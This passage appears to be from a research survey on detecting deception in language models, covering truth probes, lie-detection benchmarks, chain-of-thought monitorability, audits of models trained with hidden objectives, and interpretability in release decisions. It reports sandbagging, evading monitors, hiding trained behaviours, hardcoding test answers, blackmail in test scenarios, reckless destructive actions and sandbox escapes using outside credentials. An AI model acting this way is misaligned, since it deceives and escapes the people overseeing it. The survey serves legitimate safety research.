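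Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offer an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane, not along a single line. As a simplified example, suppose the first coordinate indicates whether a statement is true, and the second does too, but with its sign reversed when the statement contains "not". A probe trained only on the first two rows of the table learns the direction (1, 2), which is proportional to the difference between their activations. A probe trained on all four rows learns (1, 0), because the second coordinate cancels out.

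| Statement | True? | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Munich is the capital of Germany | No | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Munich is not the capital of Germany | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | No | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The direction (1, 2) correctly classifies all the statements it came from but gets both negated statements wrong. Adding negated statements to the training data fixes this, so the failure doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of truth.

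Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a conceptual objection that such repairs don't answer. They argue that even if language models have beliefs, these methods are unlikely to find them. As with the accuracy standard for belief, the problem is that a probe can succeed on settled questions by tracking something other than truth. Researchers can separate truth from a correlate only if someone has thought of that correlate, and nobody noticed that negation mattered until someone tested it.

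### Probes for strategic deception

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors moved from isolated facts to deception in realistic settings. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill's team trained their linear probe. They gave a model a factual statement under two instructions, to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, and trained the probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe was trained on "The blue whale is the..." without the word that makes the statement true or false, and had to rely on some trace of the instruction.

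They tested the probe on very different material. In one scenario, the model plays a trading assistant that uses an illegal tip and then has to report to its manager. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, was over 0.96. The paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered that figure to 73.2%.

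That would still be impressive for a probe trained on such simple statements, but most of its alarms would be false if lies were rare. Suppose one response in a thousand is a lie. Among 100,000 responses, the corrected probe would catch about 73 of the 100 lies and flag 999 honest responses, so about 7% of its alarms would be right. According to Natarajan and colleagues, later work found that such probes often raise false alarms on fiction and harmless role-play.

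Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Over ten sets of deceptive responses, the original instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each set, such as ones about lying under pressure for models under pressure, gave 0.797. That last figure is too optimistic because the researchers chose the instructions after seeing the results. They conclude that a developer should decide which kind of deception matters most and build a probe for it. This is sensible advice for a known threat, but following it means giving up on a detector for unexpected kinds of lies.

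A model's activations often contain a signal of deception even when a probe misses it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B. It reached an AUC of 0.706 on the insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the target datasets reached at least 0.869 using the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, so the role-play probe had learned the wrong combination of those directions.

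Yoo and Skapars then had a language model describe each direction and rate how likely it was to apply elsewhere. Keeping only the 19 directions rated highest raised the AUC to 0.881 on the reports, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

### Which lies the detectors catch

Kieron Kretschmar and co-authors built Liars' Bench in 2025 to cover more kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses generated by four open models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several types of probe on four of these datasets. The table gives the AUC on Mistral Small 24B for two probes that use activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. One was trained on a general set of honest and deceptive examples, and the other on half of the dataset in question.

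| Kind of lie | General probe | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating what it is, such as an AI, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender, after training to keep this secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

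The general probe detected lies that the model told under direct instruction, which most resemble its training examples. Its AUC of 0.13 for denials of knowledge is far worse than guessing, which means it usually scored the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. The comparison with the probe in the last column isn't quite fair, because that probe read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive, but a general probe that used the same question scored only 0.12 on the denials. More elaborate probes only occasionally did better, and features from sparse autoencoders worked about as well as ordinary activations.

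An alternative is to have another language model read the conversation and judge whether the first one lied. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that this judge was the strongest detector overall on Liars' Bench. It couldn't detect false denials of knowledge, because "I do not know the answer" reads the same whether or not it is true. An internal detector would be most valuable for these lies, but ordinary probes did worst on them.

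Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a prompt induces with lies that a model learns in training. They studied prompted lies in 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and detection generally improved as models became more capable. To study trained lies, they fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to hide a behavior and deny it when asked. One version treated every user as a woman, for example, and another did badly at mathematics on purpose.

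Three of their detectors didn't use the model's reasoning. One was the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors. Another used the model's activation at its yes or no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" The third used only the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions, on the theory that lying affects what a model outputs next. The table gives medians. Accuracy here is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

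| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUCs fell less than the accuracies. The two probes still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but with a threshold set on ordinary conversations, they labeled most of the responses the same way.

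A judge that read the model's chain of thought as well as its answer did best on the trained lies, with an accuracy of 0.82. This test favored the judge because Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. A model that lied without writing down its reasons could evade such a judge. For now, reading the chain of thought seems to work better than probing when the model writes out its reasoning candidly. The case for probes depends on detecting lies that leave no trace in the text, which they still do poorly.

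### Role-play and misleading cues

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked what these probes do when a model plays a character with false beliefs. They collected 8,916 responses from three models that answered as ordinary assistants or as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the state in Orwell's *1984*. They count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says in its usual role as an assistant. On this definition, a model that denies the Moon landing as a conspiracy theorist is lying, even if the denial fits the character perfectly. They chose the definition for safety reasons, since a user who reads the falsehood is misled either way.

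Most of the eight earlier probes seemed to distinguish true answers from false ones, with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer in this test followed an instruction to play a character, while every true answer followed the usual instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore put the true and false answers after the same character instruction.

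They also built tests in which the true answer conflicts with another cue the probe might rely on. For instance, one prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives the AUC on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes.

| What the probe learned from | Characters, different instructions | Characters, same instruction | Truth against following instructions |
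|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

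Most of the earlier probes apparently classified a response as honest if it followed instructions. This cue is useful when a model normally obeys an instruction to be honest, but it fails when the model is told to say something false. Some probes also relied on how probable the answer was or on what the character believed.

The new probe learned from true and false statements, with and without "not", and from questions whose instructions demand the wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience. Its perfect score in the last column isn't surprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove obedience as a cue. It also scored at least 0.900 on the characters for all three models, which is better evidence because it never trained on any characters.

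Even so, there are probably more cues to find. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three cue tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on characters with the same instruction. Each conversation also had only one question, whereas Lampinen and colleagues saw an apparent truth direction reverse over a longer conversation.

It is debatable whether the earlier probes failed at detecting lies. If a model playing a flat-earther temporarily represents the world as that character would, a probe that matches the character's beliefs reads the model's current state correctly. The probe would be wrong about the world and about the assistant's usual view, but the model wouldn't be lying in the sense that Cooney and colleagues intend.

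### Separating what a model knows from the part it plays

A model falsely denies knowledge when it knows the answer but says that it doesn't. Al Zami and colleagues tried to measure the knowledge and the denial separately in the four Liars' Bench models.

They measured the part the model plays with a persona direction, the average activation when the model plays deceptive characters minus the average when it plays honest ones. On three of the four models, this direction ranked lies across Liars' Bench better than probes trained on a single dataset did. When the model denied knowing something, however, the direction mostly responded to the wording. In 125 of the 139 lies of this kind that Llama 3.3 70B told, it claimed not to know the answer. Flagging every such claim would give an AUC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

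The researchers therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this reply 78 times when it knew the answer and 112 times when it didn't. On these replies, the main persona directions did no better on Llama and Qwen than randomly chosen directions might. The results were borderline on Gemma, and one of the persona directions beat the random ones on Mistral.

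To measure knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues had an AI assistant, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denials after every question and calculated

v = average activation (answerable questions) − average activation (unanswerable questions)

The denials are identical, so the knowledge direction v can't depend on their wording. On two models, v could distinguish lies from honest denials. It did so only by a small margin on a third model and failed on the fourth. The two sets of questions still differed in topic and style, and software could tell them apart from the text alone 95% of the time. With more closely matched questions, that figure fell to 86%, and the new direction passed all 11 tests fixed in advance.

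This probe comes closer than the others to the original argument because it checks a statement against a separate reading of what the model knows. So far it applies only to lies about whether the model knows something. To detect a false statement about the world this way, a researcher would also have to determine which answer the model represents as correct. The detectors are also still far too weak to use alone. At thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in a dataset, none of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues compared caught as many as half of the lies on any model.

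### Deception without a lie

A perfect lie detector would still miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. If a model misleads a user by truthfully saying "I ran all the tests", a probe that looks for falsehood would not flag it. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that the hard case is a model that sincerely endorses its harmful conduct, because nothing inside it contradicts its output and so there is no lie to detect.

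### Grading a detector without knowing what the model believes

All the scores above depend on someone sorting the responses into lies and honest statements. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't yet do this reliably for strategic deception, because it requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. They describe three ways the sorting can go wrong.

A model's false statement may be a reflex rather than a strategy. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without representing what its owner believes. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a response to the name. To tell a reflex from a strategy, a researcher has to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as it would if it were strategic.

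A model may also be acting out a story. One common test tells the model that it is a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with narration, describing its posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher. The model may therefore be writing a liar's dialogue, as a novelist would, without trying to fool anyone.

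Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning. It didn't when they told it to pretend to be Qwen, which suggests that in the first case it was doing more than following instructions. A researcher who had recorded Gemini's usual answer about its identity would label the new answer a lie, although it might be sincere.

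This last difficulty affects most labels. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for instance, counts a response from Liars' Bench as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. Labeling responses this way assumes that the model's view is the same with and without the instructions. That seems a safe assumption for a simple fact and a plain instruction to lie, but it is much less safe for a character, an identity or a long conversation.

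One reply is to detect known falsehoods and ignore intentions, as Liars' Bench does. Smith and colleagues accept that such examples are easier to produce, but point out that reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs raise the same problems for them. Von Klinski and colleagues' definition avoids part of the problem by comparing each response with what the assistant normally says. Researchers can apply that standard without knowing what the model believes while it plays a character. The standard may be enough to protect users from falsehoods, but a detector that uses it can show only that the output departs from the model's usual view, not whether the model is lying at that moment.

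Cooney and colleagues responded to the objection by trying to build better examples. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. For their own models, they required the belief to appear in the reasoning, then tested some of the models on tasks that depend indirectly on the belief. One model, trained to treat the user as a woman, denied knowing the user's gender when asked. But when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb can take a feminine ending, it used the feminine form. On such tasks, the newer of their two base models showed the intended belief about gender 78% of the time, and the older one 60%.

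This is better evidence of belief than earlier tests had, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that it is circular. Showing that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection. A test built this way can include only lies that some other method has caught, so it excludes the most worrying lies, which are those that other methods would miss.

Smith and colleagues suggest that models that act may be easier to judge than models that only talk, because an action can contradict a statement. If a coding assistant reports that all the tests passed, then quietly edits the code that a failing test covers, the edit is evidence that the assistant represented the failure. They warn that real cases are hard to interpret too, and that many may be reflexes.

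How much the grading problem matters depends on what a detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors can add to other evidence in an investigation, from a strong hope, that they can support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model doesn't believe it has a hidden goal". The weak hope only requires that a detector's alarms often coincide with some kind of misbehaviour, which researchers can check without settling what the model believes. The strong hope requires trustworthy labels and much higher accuracy. Even for prompted lies, the best single-layer detector that didn't read the chain of thought reached an accuracy of 0.91 on GLM 5.1. None of the models they tested had been trained to evade the detectors, and a model that had been could be harder to catch.

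## Transparency: what an inside view adds

A lie detector compares one statement with one reading of a model's internals. People who ask for transparent AI systems usually want more than that, and different people want different things. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the model rejects one.

| Who asks | What they want to know | What they can usually examine |
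|---|---|---|
| The developer | What in the training or the input led to the rejection, and how to fix it if it was wrong | Weights, activations and training data |
| An outside auditor | Whether the model has harmful tendencies that the developer missed or concealed | Inputs and outputs |
| A regulator | Whether the evidence supports what the developer and the bank claim | Documents, and whatever access the law requires |
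| The applicant | Which facts led to the rejection, and what would have changed it | The decision, perhaps with a written reason |

According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), outside auditors generally get only black-box access to models before release, despite calls for more. They can enter text and read the output, whereas white-box access would also let them inspect the model's activations or weights.

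The applicant would gain little from a list of active features. The bank could tell them more by running the application again with one fact changed. An inside view is more useful to the developer and the auditor, who are looking for problems that nobody has thought to test for. A regulator without access to the model's internals has to trust the developer's account of what they show.

Evidence about a model can come from its behaviour, its own account of its reasons, or its internals. Behaviour is the easiest to test, but tests cover only the situations tried, and a model may act differently when it represents the situation as a test. The model's own account, including its chain of thought, is easy to read but can leave out what mattered, as it did when race and gender affected a model's hiring decisions without appearing in its reasoning. Internals may show what behaviour and the model's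 account don't, but someone has to interpret them.

### When written reasoning reveals less

As a safety check, developers have a second model read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well such a check can work, which depends on whether the signs appear in the reasoning at all. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described the check as valuable but "fragile".

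OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that monitorability had decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The system card, a longer document on the model's tests and risks, calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack. Astra has more control than Sol over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. It also sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

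OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and so expects evasion to be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. On a harder task, the model would presumably have to write down some of its steps where a monitor could read them.

Most of these findings come from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show an ability more than a tendency. OpenAI also reports that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But the drop in monitorability makes this figure hard to interpret. If the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, a model that wrote down less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

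Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes activations through the same layers more than once, so that more of the computation can happen without any text. Several safety experts were alarmed mainly because they feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI itself concludes that auditing methods have to go beyond the chain of thought.

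### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can test which methods work by training a secret into a model and seeing whether an auditor who doesn't know the secret can find it. Samuel Marks and co-authors did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to believe that reward models, which score answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams, with either black-box or white-box access, then tried to discover this objective, and three succeeded.

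Four teams are too few to show how much the inside view contributed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a later game by Jordan Taylor and co-authors, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Cywiński and colleagues compared black-box and white-box tools more directly, using three kinds of secret:

- a word, such as "gold", that the model gives hints about but never says
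- an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, that the model follows but doesn't reveal
- the user's gender, which the model uses in its answers but denies having access to

The auditor was a smaller language model that was told only what kind of secret to look for. The best black-box tool was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the audited model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a variant, the audited model writes the user's next message instead, because it may have learned to keep the secret only in its own replies.

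The white-box tools included the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. To choose which autoencoder features to show the auditor, the researchers ranked them by

score = average activation on the chosen tokens × log(1 / share of all tokens that activate the feature)

A feature scores about 2.8, using natural logarithms, if its average activation is 4 and half of all tokens activate it. A feature scores about 6.9 if its average activation is only 1 but just one token in a thousand activates it. The formula therefore favours features that few tokens activate, which are more likely to carry a secret.

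When the prompts asked for the secret directly, both kinds of prefilling let the auditor find the encoded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also helped with these two secrets, but less. Almost no method worked on the secret word. A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, in which case the secret may not be present in its activations.

On ordinary prompts, where the model was using its secret, the white-box tools improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. The same tools did not help with the original models, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This is good evidence that the tools were detecting the secret itself.

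In an earlier draft, the white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret word because the researchers had trained the model on little besides its secret, which biased its activations towards the word. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. Secrets that a model acquires over a long and varied training process could be even harder to read.

### Whether internal tools beat plain questioning

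Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of secrets. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Each copy learned its behaviour from either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the copy not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or examples of both concealment and confession, with a penalty for confessing. These combinations gave 56 models.

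The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows the average success rate for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
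| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three tools listed after plain chat in the table are black-box. The five white-box tools, which include steering, had mixed results. On models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models were trained on documents, but made almost no difference if the models were trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

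An auditing agent can have the right evidence and fail to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the answers to the test cases into its code. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Steering models towards honesty also made them admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

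White-box tools sometimes made a large difference. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, but it succeeded in 15 by prefilling with a helper. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. But having that model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in nearly every run, because it wrote as users who worked at Anthropic.

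The comparison may understate what white-box access could offer. Three of the five tools read activations from the same 50 general prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour that appears only with certain users. The black-box tools with helpers could try many different prompts. A more capable auditor might also make better use of the evidence. Even so, the results don't support the idea that internal tools work where questioning fails. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

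### Reading what a model could put into words

A newer method gives readings that are easier for a person to understand. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger used to look for signs of disbelief. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either at once or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers calculated a matrix

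J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the activation at that layer for token t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would change the second. The researchers averaged it over tokens and over 1,000 texts, so that J reflects the activation's general effect and not its use in one text. The reading is then

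lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

where W_U is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its last activation into word scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The logit lens is the special case where J leaves the activation unchanged. In a simplified example, suppose a middle layer represents "fake" along its first coordinate, but the last layer uses its first coordinate for "code" and its second for "fake". The logit lens decodes the activation (3, 0) as "code". If later layers swap the two coordinates, J does the same, turning the activation into (0, 3), which the Jacobian lens decodes as "fake".

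Gurnee and colleagues tested whether what the lens detects affects what the model reports. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they swapped the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five outputs 88% of the time.

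The lens covers only a small part of what the model represents. Combinations of up to 25 word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The basic version of the lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all harmful planning would appear in the lens, since a model might carry out a well-practised behaviour automatically.

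In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. The three kinds of evidence gave different information:

- Behaviour: the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs.
- Written reasoning: in 71% of runs, the model stated that the scenario was a test.
- Internals: before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threatening", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

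The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words related to tests and fiction. The model described the scenario as a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Neither its original behaviour nor its reasoning could have shown how it would act without recognising the test. It still refused in most of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test only partly explained its good behaviour.

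The lens can also help explain behaviour that looks like a simple error. In another audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research and was given invented results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. It ignored these results and reported made-up progress instead. While it processed the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model apparently took the results for an attempt to manipulate it, which a reader couldn't have learned from its answer.

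Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model that Marks and co-authors had trained to exploit reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the prompt was an unrelated sum. They never appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens didn't find them. But the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have seen them listed among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

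In a test on a model trained to cheat at coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were prominent in the reading of its internal state when it started to answer harmless coding requests. They were already prominent after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat on a large share of tasks. The reading might therefore reflect an association from those documents as much as an intention to deceive.

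### Internal evidence in release decisions

Anthropic now considers this kind of evidence when it assesses models for release. All Things How reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic released the model without fully resolving the question.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model represents these actions as violations while it carries them out. This finding affects the remedy. Teaching the model the rule might help if it didn't represent the action as forbidden, but a model that already represents the rule needs some other correction. Anthropic still released the model, and it rates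 the alignment risk as "very low" in a later version of the card (Anthropic, 2026).

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised that assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, so the change was based on evidence from behaviour.

The most recent release shows why observing behaviour may not be enough. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain a model's actions. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

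But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the version with stricter safeguards, also flagged scenarios as possible tests more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement in the sandbox could come from recognising the test. Repeating the scenarios with that recognition suppressed, as Gurnee and colleagues did for blackmail, would help to show how much. Help Net Security lists interpretability among the kinds of evidence Anthropic uses, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

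### Reasons for doubt

A readable explanation can still be incomplete or wrong. The Jacobian lens leaves out most of what activations contain, and one of the white-box tools that Cywiński and colleagues tried sometimes returned words for both genders, which could mislead the auditor. Defenders can reply that an incomplete reading is still useful as long as someone tests it by intervening. The blackmail experiment included such a test, but the list of suspicious words in the cheating model is weaker evidence because it shows only that the words were present.

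It is also uncertain whether the methods will work on larger models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw output of white-box tools was too long and noisy for an agent, so they had to filter it in several stages. The Jacobian lens is more encouraging because it needs one matrix per layer and produced readable results on several commercial Claude models. Outsiders can't repeat those experiments without access to the models' activations, but they can try the method on open models, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does with a small example.

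Sceptics can also argue that simpler tests are enough, and the audits with planted secrets mostly support this view. Prefilling and varied prompts found more than the internal tools did, at least when the model could be led to reveal its secret. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary conversation over several turns might have uncovered their secrets too. But these experiments don't settle what to do about a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, since it may recognise further questioning as a test too.

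For now, it seems sensible for an auditor to start with behaviour and use internal tools for specific questions that can't be settled by observing behaviour, such as whether a model recognised a test or represented an action as forbidden. Sutradhar and Roger's warning about training on a measure of belief also applies to the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when interrupted, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" then became more prominent in the lens even when nobody interrupted it. The model's behaviour also improved, but another training method might improve the lens readings without improving behaviour.

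### Using the same tools to insert falsehoods

A method for correcting facts in a model can also insert false ones, as the experiments with ROME and document training showed. Someone could publish an altered copy of an open model that gives false information on one subject and behaves normally on everything else. Ordinary benchmarks would probably miss the change because they are unlikely to include questions on that subject. The AuditBench model whose answers favour Russia's interests shows that ordinary training can also plant a hidden political bias.

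Access to the weights makes such changes possible, but it can also help people detect them. In work cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, Julian Minder and co-authors had an agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This comparison requires a trusted copy of the original model, and it may work less well when the change is part of longer, more varied training.
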